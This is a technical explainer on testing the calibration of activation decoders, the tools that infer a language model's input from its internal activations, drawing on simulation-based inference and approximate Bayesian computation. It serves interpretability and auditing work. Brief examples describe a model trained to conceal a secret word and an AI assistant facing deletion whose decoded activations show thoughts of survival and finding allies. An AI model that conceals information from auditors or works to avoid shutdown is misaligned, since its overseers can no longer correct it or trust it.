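# Checking the calibration of tools that infer inputs from neural network activations

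## What activation decoders do and what calibration would mean

An activation decoder is a machine learning model that takes a vector of numbers from inside a neural network and generates text that could have produced that vector. Researchers build decoders to find out what a language model is processing when its written output does not show it. Usually many texts fit the same vector, so each text the decoder samples is one guess among several. A decoder is calibrated if those guesses have the right spread, meaning that whatever holds in 80% of its samples is true about 80% of the time. Statisticians have already developed tests of this property for scientific simulators, and the tests carry over to activation decoders because the two problems have the same mathematical form.

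### What a decoder takes in and gives back

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the list for one token after one layer. In Qwen3.6-27B, an open model used in several recent studies, each activation contains 5,120 numbers. The model that supplies the activation is called the target network.

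Auditors, who check models for dangerous or concealed behaviour, care about activations because a model's text can leave things out. A common demonstration uses the party game Taboo. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a language model that had been given extra training to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. A second model, given only the first model's activations, named the word. When Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran this task with four such activation-reading models in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the models' accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%.

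In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) give a less artificial example. They took a transcript in which emails reveal that an AI assistant called Alex faces a scheduled wipe at 5 pm, and fed their decoder the activations at two colons in an email's timestamp. From the first colon, the decoder generated text about imminent deletion and survival, and from the second, text about finding allies to trust. An auditor would want to see output like this, but nobody has a known correct answer to compare it with, so the auditor has to decide how far to trust a few lines of generated text.

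Decoders are usually trained on activations paired with the inputs that caused them. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) collected these pairs by running a target network on many inputs, then trained a second language model to generate the input from the activation. One of their target networks counted how often a certain letter occurs in a string. For an activation from its first layer, the samples that matched closely all shared both the letter and the count. For an activation later in the network, they shared the count but not the letter. The researchers concluded that the network had kept the count and mostly dropped the letter.

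A user who reads a decoder this way assumes that the activation contains the details that stay constant across samples and lacks those that vary. If the samples vary too little, the user will infer that the activation carries information it does not.

Decoders come in three kinds. Input generators, like the one just described, return texts that could have been the target network's input. Activation oracles, like the model that named the Taboo word, answer questions that the user asks in ordinary language. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair a model that describes an activation in text with a model that rebuilds the activation from the description. The statistical argument most clearly applies to input generators, because a true answer exists and the tester has a record of it.

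### Prior, likelihood and posterior in a four-prompt world

Suppose a target network only ever receives four prompts, and an auditor records the activation at the third word of each. (Assume one token per word.)

| Prompt | Share of all prompts | Activation at third word | Probability once the auditor sees activation *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Summarize this contract" | 40% | *a* | 80% |
| B: "Summarize this contract but hide the penalty clause" | 10% | *a* | 20% |
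| C: "Translate this letter" | 30% | *b* | 0% |
| D: "Write a poem" | 20% | *c* | 0% |

The second column is the prior, the probability of each prompt before observing the activation. The likelihood is the probability of the observed activation given a prompt. Here it is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D, because the network is deterministic. The posterior, in the last column, is the probability of each prompt given the observed activation. Bayes' theorem gives it as prior times likelihood, rescaled to sum to one, so A gets 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

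Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and those before it. Prompts A and B are identical up to "contract", so they share an activation there, and it contains no information about the penalty clause. The 80:20 split therefore comes entirely from the prior, and an auditor with a different corpus of prompts would correctly get a different split.

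Exact ties between prompts that *begin* differently are an idealization. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that, under conditions the language model GPT-2 meets, no two different texts produce the same full set of last-layer activations. In practice, near-ties take the place of the exact ties in the example, and someone has to decide how close activations must be to count as tied. Statisticians call this choice the noise kernel.

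### The same problem in the sciences

Computing the posterior by hand is possible with four prompts but not with all possible texts. Scientists have long had the same problem with their own models. A physicist may have a program that turns parameters into simulated data, and want to infer the parameters from real data. Simulation-based inference is a family of methods for doing this that require only the ability to run the program.

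Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the method with the example of a thrown ball. The task is to infer the throwing angle from the distance, which also varies with a random tailwind. They draw 1,000 angles from the prior, simulate a throw for each, and train a neural network on the resulting pairs to turn a distance into a distribution over angles. For a ball that lands at 13 metres, the distribution has two peaks, because a low or high throw can land there but one at a middling angle cannot. A method that returned only a single best angle would miss one of the peaks.

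After training, the network returns a posterior for any new distance without further simulation. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because one round of training serves every later use. An activation decoder is an amortized sampler in this sense.

| Simulation-based inference | Activation decoding |
|---|---|
| Parameter (the throwing angle) | Input text |
| Prior over parameters | Input prior: in practice, the decoder's training corpus |
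| Simulator | Forward pass of the target network |
| Simulated observation (the distance) | Activation |
| Inference network | Activation decoder |
| Posterior sample | Generated text |
| Simulation kept out of training | Held-out pair: an unused input with its activation |

The mapping is close but two differences matter a good deal.

In science, a simulator approximates nature. If the real ball has a spin that the program leaves out, the posterior may be badly wrong however well the network trained, which statisticians call misspecification. With activation decoders, the target network's forward pass is itself the object under study, and anyone with access to the weights can run it again exactly. A user can therefore feed each sampled text to the target network and measure how far the new activation lies from the observed one. This check, called re-encoding, identifies samples that do not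 fit. It cannot reveal texts that would have fitted but were never sampled, so a decoder that always returned prompt A for activation *a* would pass every time. The prior can also be wrong even when the simulator is exact, because the activation that worries an auditor may come from a text quite unlike the training corpus.

The other difference is that the unknown is a long piece of text. In a typical astronomy application, *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) infers 16 numbers that describe a pair of stars, and checks the result on 4,999 simulated systems by finding where each true value falls among the sampled ones. The measured coverage closely followed the stated levels, with slightly too little uncertainty on one parameter. That procedure needs values that can be put in order, such as a star's mass, and prompts have no natural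 order. There are also about 10³²⁰ possible texts of 64 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A tester therefore has to pick some number to compute from each text, such as its length or whether it contains a person's name (coded as 0 or 1), and compare true and sampled inputs on that. Statisticians call such a number a test quantity, and a poorly chosen one can make a bad decoder appear well calibrated.

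### Why next-token training aims at the posterior

At least in the ideal case, a model should end up sampling from the correct distribution over all the texts that fit, even though it is trained to reproduce one particular text.

Write *x* for the input, *a* for the activation, *p*(*x* | *a*) for the true posterior and *q*(*x* | *a*) for the probability that the decoder gives to *x*. A language model generates one token at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The usual training loss adds up the negative logarithms of those token probabilities, so over a whole text it equals −log *q*(*x* | *a*). For one fixed activation, the average loss over the inputs that could have produced it is

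−Σ *p*(*x* | *a*) log *q*(*x* | *a*) = Σ *p*(*x* | *a*) log [*p*(*x* | *a*) / *q*(*x* | *a*)] − Σ *p*(*x* | *a*) log *p*(*x* | *a*).

The last term is the entropy of the posterior, which does not depend on the decoder. The term before it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *q* to *p*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So for each activation, the loss is lowest when *q* equals the posterior. Thiele (2026) derives this result for scientific parameters in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, and the derivation does not require the unknown to be a number.

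In the four-prompt example, when the auditor sees *a*, a decoder that gives A 80% and B 20% has an average loss of 0.72 bits. The loss rises to 1.00 bit if the decoder splits them evenly, and to 0.92 bits if it is overconfident and gives A 95%. A decoder that never generates B has an infinite loss, because B is sometimes the true input. Huang and colleagues use this last fact to argue that their decoder is unlikely to miss whole groups of inputs.

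The argument assumes unlimited training data, a decoder flexible enough to represent the posterior, and training that finds the optimum. No real decoder meets any of these conditions, so the result needs checking. Thiele warns that with limited simulations the inferred posteriors "can easily be quite wrong".

Small changes to the loss also alter the distribution a decoder is trained to match. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train an input generator with a loss that divides each text's total by its number of tokens, including an end marker. A text of 9 tokens therefore gets six times the weight of a text of 59. The optimum becomes the posterior for a corpus reweighted toward short texts by the same factor, rather than the posterior for the original corpus. Even with perfect training, the generator's samples would be too short when tested against the original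 corpus.

Other objectives do not target the posterior. De Schamphelaere and colleagues begin with ordinary training on pairs, then switch to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Their reward is the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between the supplied activation and the activations of the generated text, minus a small penalty for length. For activation *a*, always returning A or always returning B would earn nearly the full reward. The reward does not favour an 80:20 split between them, and the training has no term to keep the decoder close to its earlier distribution.

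The decoder is very good at finding texts that match an activation. A single sample reached an average similarity of 0.76 on held-out activations, against 0.57 for the best match in a search through 10 million tokens of web text. Its samples were less varied, however. For directions from a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary of directions in activation space), eight samples amounted to about 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for eight texts from the corpus search. This does not prove that the decoder is overconfident about real activations, since the correct amount of variety is unknown, but it does mean that a test is needed before anyone treats frequencies among its samples as probabilities. Calibration does not apply to some uses of the decoder. For example, a direction that a researcher builds by subtracting one average from another did not come from any single text, so there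 is no true input to compare the samples with.

### Calibrated, accurate and informative

Thiele illustrates calibration by imagining the true input mixed in with the samples a decoder draws for an activation. If the decoder samples from the exact posterior, no strategy can pick out the true input more often than chance. In terms of coverage, if the decoder assigns 80% probability to some set of texts, then over many held-out pairs the true text should fall in such sets 80% of the time.

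Calibration is distinct from accuracy and from informativeness, which is how much the decoder narrows down the possibilities compared with the prior. Three decoders for the four-prompt world show that a decoder can have one of these properties without another.

| Decoder | Output for activation *a* | Chance that one sample is the true prompt, over all activations | Average loss | Calibrated on average? |
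|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | A 80%, B 20% | 84% | 0.36 bits | Yes |
| Best guess | A always | 90% | Infinite | No |
| Prior only | A 40%, C 30%, D 20%, B 10% | 30% | 1.85 bits | Yes |

The best-guess decoder is the most accurate of the three, but its errors are the worst kind for an auditor. It returns the harmless prompt every time, so it always misses the one in five cases where the user asked to hide the penalty clause. Scoring the decoders on accuracy alone would still favor it.

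The prior-only decoder ignores the activation and draws prompts from the corpus. It is useless but calibrated on average: it gives A and C together 70%, and over all prompts the truth is A or C 70% of the time. If the true prompt is mixed in with its samples, nobody can pick it out from the texts alone, because both come from the same distribution. Papers in both fields make similar observations. *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs* (Wu, Goodman and Ermon, 2021) notes that a classifier can trivially bring its calibration error to zero by ignoring its input. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) attributes some of its method's good calibration results to a side effect that pulls the posterior toward the prior.

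The prior-only decoder is calibrated only on average. Among cases with activation *a*, it gives A a probability of 40%, but A is correct 80% of the time. A test that takes the activation into account can detect this error, unlike one that looks only at the texts. The held-out loss also reveals it, because the gap between 1.85 and 0.36 bits is exactly the information about the prompt that the activation carries and the decoder discards.

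A wide spread can be correct, though. Huang and colleagues examined an activation at the plus sign in a network that adds three-digit numbers. The activation hardly changed across all possible inputs, and replacing it with its average had almost no effect on the network's answers. A decoder should therefore treat nearly any input as possible for such an activation. One that returned specific sums would be less correct, even though it would look more impressive.

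Published attempts to improve decoders mostly pursue accuracy, sometimes making the output distribution visibly worse. After ordinary training, Zhao and colleagues rank sampled texts by how well a separate model can answer questions from them, then train the decoder to prefer the higher-ranked texts. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four rounds of this raised the score for recovering the gist of the input from 0.42 to 0.59, and the score for details from 0.50 to 0.62. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token runs are repeats also rose, from 0.6% to 28%. Few of the true inputs, which included encyclopedia passages, news items and user messages, can be that repetitive, so someone could often find the true text among these samples by discarding the repetitive ones. Although the decoder recovers more of the content than before, its output distribution is almost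 certainly further from the posterior.

### Whether anyone has run these tests on decoders

A non-exhaustive search of arXiv found no published rank or coverage test of a decoder that generates inputs. Such a test could well appear in the appendix of a paper on another topic.

The closest thing to a calibration test is in *InversionView*. The addition network has only 810,000 possible inputs, so Huang and colleagues could compute the decoder's probability for every input, which they did for eight activations. They found no input that lay close to the observed activation but had a disproportionately low probability. This is good evidence that the decoder does not leave out whole groups of matching inputs, but it does not show whether the probabilities are the right size. For much of their work, the researchers did not want calibrated probabilities. They deliberately made the sampling more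 random and added noise to the activation to see a wider range of matches.

Other work tests related properties. In 2021, Wu and colleagues described decoding as sampling from the inputs that share an activation, but they measured the calibration of an image classifier they had trained alongside the decoder, not the decoder's. Torrielli and colleagues present the first study of confidence for activation oracles, testing whether the stated confidence in a one-word answer matches how often the answer is right. For input generators, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report similarity after re-encoding, and Zhao and colleagues report how much content survives.

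So the case for using these tests on decoders rests on the mathematics above and on separate experience in the two fields, with no worked example to follow. The computation required is not much of an obstacle. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, point out that a calibration check usually requires fitting a model to hundreds of simulated data sets, which is slow with traditional methods but takes very little computation with an amortized one. For an activation decoder, each additional trial takes one forward pass of the target network and a batch of samples.

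## Defining the correct distribution before testing

A calibration test compares a decoder's samples with a correct distribution, which the tester must specify first. This means specifying the input prior, the layer, the token position, the noise kernel and the sampling temperature (which controls how random a language model's choices are). Changing any of these can make the same decoder fail a test it had passed. In the four-prompt world, the decoder that gives prompt A 80% and prompt B 20% would be off by 30 percentage points if the corpus contained equal numbers of each.

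Statisticians faced the same problem with approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), an older kind of simulation-based inference. ABC draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from each, and keeps the parameters whose data are close enough to the real observation. *Diagnostic tools for approximate Bayesian computation using the coverage property* (Prangle, Blum and colleagues, 2013) defines coverage relative to a stated distribution of test cases, each consisting of a true parameter and the data it produced. The paper proves that the exact posterior has correct coverage as long as the true parameter, given the data, follows that posterior. Anyone testing a decoder therefore has to generate test pairs by the same process, including the noise, that the decoder's target posterior assumes.

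### Without noise, only one text fits

Write *f*(*x*) for the activation that the target network produces from input *x* at a fixed layer and position. For a deterministic network the likelihood is 1 for inputs with *f*(*x*) = *a* and 0 for all others, so Bayes' theorem reduces to

*p*(*x* | *a*) = *p*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*x*′) if *f*(*x*) = *a*, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over every input *x*′ that produces *a*. Mathematicians call this set of inputs the preimage of *a*. The posterior is just the prior restricted to the preimage and rescaled.

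The activation's token position matters because later text does not affect the activation and enters the posterior only through the prior. If a decoder writes whole documents, a test on whole documents partly measures how well it imitates the corpus after that position. A tester can avoid this by cutting both the true and the sampled texts at the token that supplied the activation.

Huang and colleagues' decoder writes an input without marking which token the activation belongs to, and they then pick the token whose activation is closest to the observed one. This suits exploratory reading, but it gives a different distribution from the posterior, which would add up the probabilities of all the positions in a text that fit.

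*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that the preimage of a real activation almost always contains only one text. The theorem covers transformers that process text from left to right, as most current language models do. In these models, two different prompts give different activations at their last token, with probability one over the random starting weights.

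The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the network's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because all the network's components are. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights where the distance is not zero, so it can be zero only on a set with no volume. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of producing a collision, where both prompts have the same activations. Training does not create collisions either, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of weights with volume into a set without any. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

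Someone can still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors, but collisions seem very hard to find in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two activations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the analysis to each layer separately, using models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families. It found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a few at 4 bits. The hardest pairs to separate also moved closer together as prompts got longer.

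Without noise, the posterior for the text up to the chosen token assigns 100% probability to a single text. The prior doesn't matter as long as it gives that text some probability. A calibration test against this posterior only tests exact recovery, and any other text among the samples is an error.

Exact recovery is possible when every token's activation is available. Nikolaou and colleagues rebuild a prompt one token at a time by trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded activation. On GPT-2 Small, this recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without a mistake, taking 28 seconds each on average. They show only that recovery from a single activation is possible in principle, and leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* makes the general point that there is one correct answer and the difficulty is computing it.

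However, even a perfect method would not give interpretability researchers what they want, because an auditor often already has the prompt and wants to know which parts of it the network still represents in a usable way. At the plus sign in the addition network of Huang and colleagues, for example, no two inputs produce activations that differ by more than 1.84% of the activation's length. Differences that small may still identify the digits before the plus sign, but the network does not visibly use them. A useful target has to treat such inputs as matches.

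### Letting near matches count

Suppose that the decoder receives *z*′ = *f*(*x*) + *e*, where *e* is random noise with density *k*. The probability density of *z*′ given *x* is then *k*(*z*′ − *f*(*x*)), and Bayes' theorem gives

*p*(*x* | *z*′) ∝ *p*(*x*) *k*(*z*′ − *f*(*x*)).

A text gets a high probability if it is common and its activation lies close to the observed one. The function *k* is the noise kernel, and its width is the bandwidth.

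*Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (Wilkinson, 2008) reaches the same formula by starting from a sampling procedure. If someone draws inputs from the prior and accepts each with probability proportional to *k*(*z*′ − *f*(*x*)), the accepted inputs follow exactly this posterior. For a deterministic network, this is because the probability of drawing *x* and then accepting it is proportional to *p*(*x*) *k*(*z*′ − *f*(*x*)). The usual form of ABC accepts only inputs for which *f*(*x*) is within some distance of *z*′, which amounts to assuming uniform noise inside a ball. Wilkinson describes the result as "exact inference, but for the wrong model".

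To see how much the bandwidth matters, suppose that each activation is a single number. Prompts A and B give 0, C gives 1 and D gives 3. The decoder receives 0, and the noise is normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of the noise | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| 1 | 58% | 15% | 27% | 0% |
| Unlimited | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% |

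Each row is the correct posterior for its noise level, rounded to the nearest percent. If a decoder gives C 27%, we can't tell whether that is correct without knowing the noise level. The ratio of A to B is always 4 to 1 because the two prompts share an activation, so noise doesn't change their relative probabilities.

The shape of the kernel also matters. *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) observes that a hard cutoff would be an unconventional noise model in almost any other application. It is especially odd for activations because nearly all of a ball's volume in 5,120 dimensions lies next to its surface, so the uniform noise it implies almost always moves the activation by nearly the full permitted distance. Normally distributed noise also moves the activation by a fairly constant distance in so many dimensions, but it has no edge beyond which a text becomes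 impossible.

Some distance measures do not define a noise distribution. Cosine distance ignores a vector's length, so a kernel based on it spreads its probability over an unlimited range of lengths. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025) encountered this problem in *InverseScope* and required the noisy activation's length to stay within 10% of the original's.

A related mistake can occur when the noise grows with the length of the clean activation. The distribution is proper, but its normalizing constant differs between texts and must stay in the formula. With 5,120 numbers per activation, dropping the constant would misweight two texts relative to each other by a factor of about 10²² if their activations differed in length by 1%. Using one absolute noise level per layer is simpler.

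Nobody can sample this posterior by brute force at realistic sizes. In *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (ABC), Fearnhead and Prangle (2010) show that for a small bandwidth *h* and *d*-dimensional data, the share of prior draws that ABC accepts is proportional to *hᵈ*. If activations filled all 5,120 dimensions, halving the bandwidth would divide the acceptance rate by about 10¹⁵⁴¹. Real activations are less spread out, but this scaling is why researchers train a decoder instead.

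### Choosing the bandwidth

If the activations contain real noise, that noise should determine the bandwidth. For example, an auditor who reads activations stored at 8 bits per number could use the rounding error. *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* notes that ABC recovers the correct posterior when the kernel matches the true error distribution.

There is usually little real noise, and choosing the bandwidth means deciding which differences are too small to count. That decision is probably best based on the target network's own behaviour. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) uses a standard approximation for the effect of a small shift *δ* in an activation. On average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's next-token distributions before and after the shift is about ½ *δ*ᵀ*Fδ*. *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes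 how strongly the output responds to movement in each direction. For independent noise of variance *σ*² on every number in the activation, the expected divergence is ½ *σ*² times the sum of *F*'s diagonal entries. A tester who will tolerate a divergence of 0.01 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) can set *σ*² to 0.02 divided by that sum.

The approximation holds only for small shifts. In Mistral-7B, Bell removed the activation's components along the 128 directions with the highest estimated sensitivity, and the output changed by only 0.06 nats. It is safer to add the noise, run the rest of the network and measure the change directly. This measures only the effect on the next token, though, and an activation in the middle of a prompt also influences later tokens.

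A bandwidth chosen this way may still be so narrow that the posterior concentrates on a single input. Bell tested 1,536 forms of normally distributed noise, looking for one that would hide a user's prompt while leaving the network's predictions usable. None did both even moderately well. In one experiment on Mistral-7B, several simple kinds of noise changed the output by about 7 nats, a very large change, yet a search for the nearest activation still picked the right prompt out of 500 at least 93% of the time. Small differences across thousands of coordinates add up, so an activation can identify its prompt even after noise has ruined the prediction.

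Before running a calibration test, the tester should estimate how many texts the kernel gives substantial weight. One way is to take several thousand texts from the corpus, compute the kernel weight *w* of each for a given noisy activation, and calculate (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which is roughly the number of texts that share the probability. If this number is close to 1 for most activations, the kernel may be so narrow that the test again measures only exact recovery, but the sample may also be too small to contain close neighbours.

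Huang and colleagues look at the samples and choose a threshold at which the samples share a coherent concept. In the addition network, for example, a very small threshold yields only inputs whose first number begins with 5 and whose second begins with 7. A larger threshold also admits inputs with the 5 and 7 swapped, and a still larger one requires only that one of the numbers begin with 5. Huang and colleagues note that these interpretations agree with one another and differ in detail. But in a calibration test, the tester has to fix the threshold before seeing any samples, because otherwise the tester can adjust the target distribution until the decoder passes.

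Prangle and colleagues choose the bandwidth in ABC by looking for the largest value at which coverage still approximately holds. This works because their target is the posterior without noise, and the kernel is only an approximation that saves computing time. For an activation decoder, the noise is part of the target, so a perfect decoder has correct coverage at every bandwidth and coverage cannot be used to choose one.

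### A Gaussian example with a known answer

In one dimension the correct posterior has a simple formula, so it is easy to see what a test does. Let the input *x* be drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network returns *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the decoder receives *z*′ = *x* + *e*, where the noise *e* has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

When the prior and the noise are both normal, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up to the posterior precision. The prior has precision 1 and the noise has precision 1/0.25 = 4, so the posterior has precision 5, variance 0.2 and standard deviation 0.447. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the observation, weighted by precision, which is (1 × 0 + 4 × *z*′)/5 = 0.8*z*′. A correct decoder's 90% interval is therefore 0.8*z*′ ± 0.74.

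When the tester adds the noise, the interval's centre differs from the true value by 0.2*x* − 0.8*e*. This error has variance 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, which equals the posterior variance, and the interval contains the true value 90% of the time.

Now suppose the tester forgets the noise and feeds in clean activations, so that *z*′ = *x*. The interval's centre is then off by only 0.2*x*, so the interval misses the true value only if *x* is more than 3.68 away from zero. It contains the true value about 99.98% of the time. The tester would conclude that the decoder is badly underconfident, although it is exactly right for the task it was built for.

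| Activations in training | Activations in testing | Ideal decoder's 90% interval | How often it contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Noisy | 0.8*z*′ ± 0.74 | 90% |
| Noisy | Clean | 0.8*z*′ ± 0.74 | 99.98% |
| Clean | Clean | *z*′ exactly | 100% |
| Clean | Noisy | *z*′ exactly | 0% |

The last two rows describe a decoder that learned the posterior without noise. It returns only the observed number, which is perfect on clean activations and always wrong on noisy ones.

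Ordinary ABC is not calibrated in general, but Fearnhead and Prangle prove that it becomes calibrated if the user first adds a random draw from the kernel to the observation, because the data then come from the process that the posterior assumes. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (2020) adds that on clean data, ABC is calibrated when the tolerance is zero, where it gives the exact posterior, or infinite, where it returns the prior, but generally not in between.

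Marin and Robert, in *Some discussions of D. Fearnhead and D. Prangle's Read Paper* (2012), objected that adding noise removes information from the observation, and questioned the value of calibration when even the prior is calibrated. The first objection matters little when testing a decoder, because the tester adds noise to a held-out activation whose text is already known. It does apply to an audit, where the auditor has one clean activation and would rather not degrade it. Fearnhead and Prangle themselves recommend leaving out the noise for a single data set when the bandwidth is small, because the estimates are then more accurate.

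They recommend the noisy version for combining evidence from many data sets. In their example, the data come from a normal distribution with unknown variance *σ*², and the kernel has a smaller variance *τ*. As clean data accumulate, the posterior from ordinary ABC concentrates on a variance of *σ*² − *τ*, because the method counts part of the spread as noise that nobody added. An auditor who pools decoder results over thousands of clean activations could make a similar mistake.

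Auditing a decoder on clean activations can hide its failures on rare inputs. In the Gaussian example, the decoder errs on the side of caution for ordinary inputs, but it misses every input beyond 3.68 because it pulls its estimate toward common values to correct for noise that is absent. If *x* is 4, for example, its interval runs from 2.46 to 3.94. Average coverage still looks good because such inputs make up only about one in 4,000, but an auditor may be looking for inputs that rare.

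### What InversionView and InverseScope sample

No published decoder that generates inputs comes with a full specification of this kind. InversionView, by Huang and colleagues, and InverseScope, which Luo and colleagues developed from it, come closest.

InversionView counts an input as a match if its activation differs from the observed one by at most some fraction of the observed activation's length, usually 10%. For GPT-2, it uses cosine distance instead. This threshold defines a set of inputs but does not assign them probabilities, so a tester would have to add a prior.

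The decoder does not learn this target directly, because the researchers train it on clean activations. They acknowledge that its ideal output is the posterior without noise, which is too concentrated for their purpose, so they widen it when sampling. For each activation, they draw texts at several temperatures from 0.5 to 2, sometimes adding noise to the activation, and run every text through the target network to measure its distance. They then select 100 texts for inspection so that matches make up 60% to 80% where possible. These texts show well what matches and what nearly matches, but their frequencies come from the selection procedure.

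Adding noise only at the sampling stage does not reproduce the noisy posterior. In the Gaussian example, an ideal decoder trained on clean activations would return *x* plus the added noise. Its samples would centre on *x* with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the prior would not affect them.

Changing the temperature also changes the distribution. At temperature *τ*, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales. Prompts A and B differ at just one choice, whether to stop after "contract" or go on. A temperature of 2 turns their 80:20 split into 67:33, and a temperature of 0.5 turns it into 94:6.

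Raising the temperature cannot replace widening the kernel, because more noise should make the decoder rely more on the prior, and a higher temperature does not do this. Applying a temperature of 2.5 to the Gaussian posterior as a whole raises its standard deviation from 0.447 to 0.707 but leaves its mean at 0.8*z*′. The correct posterior for noise with a standard deviation of 1 has the same width, but its mean is 0.5*z*′.

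Text adds a further complication because the sampler adjusts probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a decoder begins with "Yes" or "No" equally often, "Yes" ends the text, and "No" leads to 100 equally likely endings. At temperature 2, token-by-token sampling still produces "Yes" half the time. Applying the same temperature to the probabilities of whole texts would instead produce "Yes" 9% of the time. A calibration test should therefore sample at temperature 1, with no rule that discards unlikely tokens, unless the tester wants to evaluate a different setting as a possible fix.

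Huang and colleagues also distinguish the correctness of the samples from their completeness. Correctness means that every text presented as a match really is one, which re-encoding guarantees. Completeness means that the samples represent the whole set of matches. This is harder to establish, and they checked it by enumeration only for the addition network. Completeness is still a weaker requirement than calibration. A decoder that gives prompt B a probability of 5% instead of 20% will still produce B sometimes, so the samples won't leave it out, but an auditor who relied on the decoder's frequencies would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

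InverseScope adds noise during training, as the derivation requires. Luo and colleagues draw an input from a task-specific prior, record its activation, add noise that matches the kernel, and train the decoder to recover the input from the noisy activation. They found that without the noise, the decoder tended to memorize which activation went with which input. When they use the decoder, however, they give it the clean activation, which is the case in the second row of the table above.

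The paper defines its target as *P*(*x*; *ẑ*) ∝ *k*(*d*(*f*(*x*), *ẑ*)/*ε*), where *ẑ* is the observed activation, *k* a kernel, *d* a distance and *ε* the bandwidth. This formula omits the prior *p*(*x*). The training inputs are sampled from that prior, so the decoder learns *p*(*x*) times the kernel. The two distributions agree when the prior is uniform, as it is in the paper's main comparison. The inputs there are unfinished sentences about one person giving something to another, filled in from templates with equal probability.

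When the prior is uneven, the written formula and the distribution learned in training differ. The formula would give prompts A and B 50% each, while training would teach 80% and 20%. The formula is unusable as a calibration target for ordinary text, because it gives a meaningless string of tokens as much weight as a sentence whenever their activations are equally close to the observed one. A calibration test should use the version that includes the prior.

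Luo and colleagues evaluate their sampler, InverseScope, by its rejection rate, the share of generated texts whose activations fall outside the threshold. Across 144 components of GPT-2 Small, the average rate fell from 10.2% with InversionView to 3.5% with InverseScope. For the worst component, it fell from 60.5% to 31.7%. Some of the gain may come from the sampling conditions, since they followed the earlier protocol of adding noise to the activation for InversionView but not for InverseScope.

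The rejection rate comes from re-encoding, so it measures whether samples are valid but not completeness. A lower rate is not always better. In the Gaussian example, about 5% of samples from the exact posterior lie more than 1 away from the observed activation. A decoder that only repeated the observation would never produce such a sample, but it would be wrong about the uncertainty in every case.

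### Choosing held-out pairs

The test pairs have to follow the specified distribution and be new to the decoder. They should also be independent of one another, because the usual statistical tests assume independence. All three conditions are easy to violate with text.

The tester should split the corpus by document before extracting any activations, because one document yields many pairs whose texts overlap heavily. For the counting network, Huang and colleagues sampled 100 million training pairs from 1.56 million strings, an average of at least 64 pairs per string. A random split of pairs like these would put nearly every test string in the training set too, with a different activation, so the decoder could do well by memorizing the strings.

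Near-duplicates in different documents cause the same problem. For the sentence task, Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples from about 3 million combinations of templates, names, places and objects. Many test sentences probably differ from some training sentence by a single word. Their other data set, which asks about attributes of entities such as cities, has a stricter split, in which no entity appears in both the training and test sets.

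It is best to remove near-duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it and training the decoder. Removing them only from the test set changes the prior, because the remaining texts are more unusual than the ones the decoder learned from. A poor result could then reflect this mismatch rather than poor calibration. If someone else trained the decoder, removing near-duplicates only from the test set may be the only option, and the tester should report results with and without them.

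Each document should supply only one activation. Suppose a tester takes 20 activations from each of 100 documents, and the outcomes within a document have a correlation of 0.5. The 2,000 results then carry about as much information as 190 independent ones. For a measured coverage of 90%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, while assuming independence would give 0.7. A tester who relied on the smaller figure could easily mistake chance variation for a defect in the decoder.

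If the decoder was trained on every token position, long documents contributed more training pairs than short ones. A test that picks documents with equal probability and takes one activation from each therefore overrepresents short documents. The tester can correct this by choosing each document with probability proportional to its number of usable positions, and then choosing one of those positions at random.

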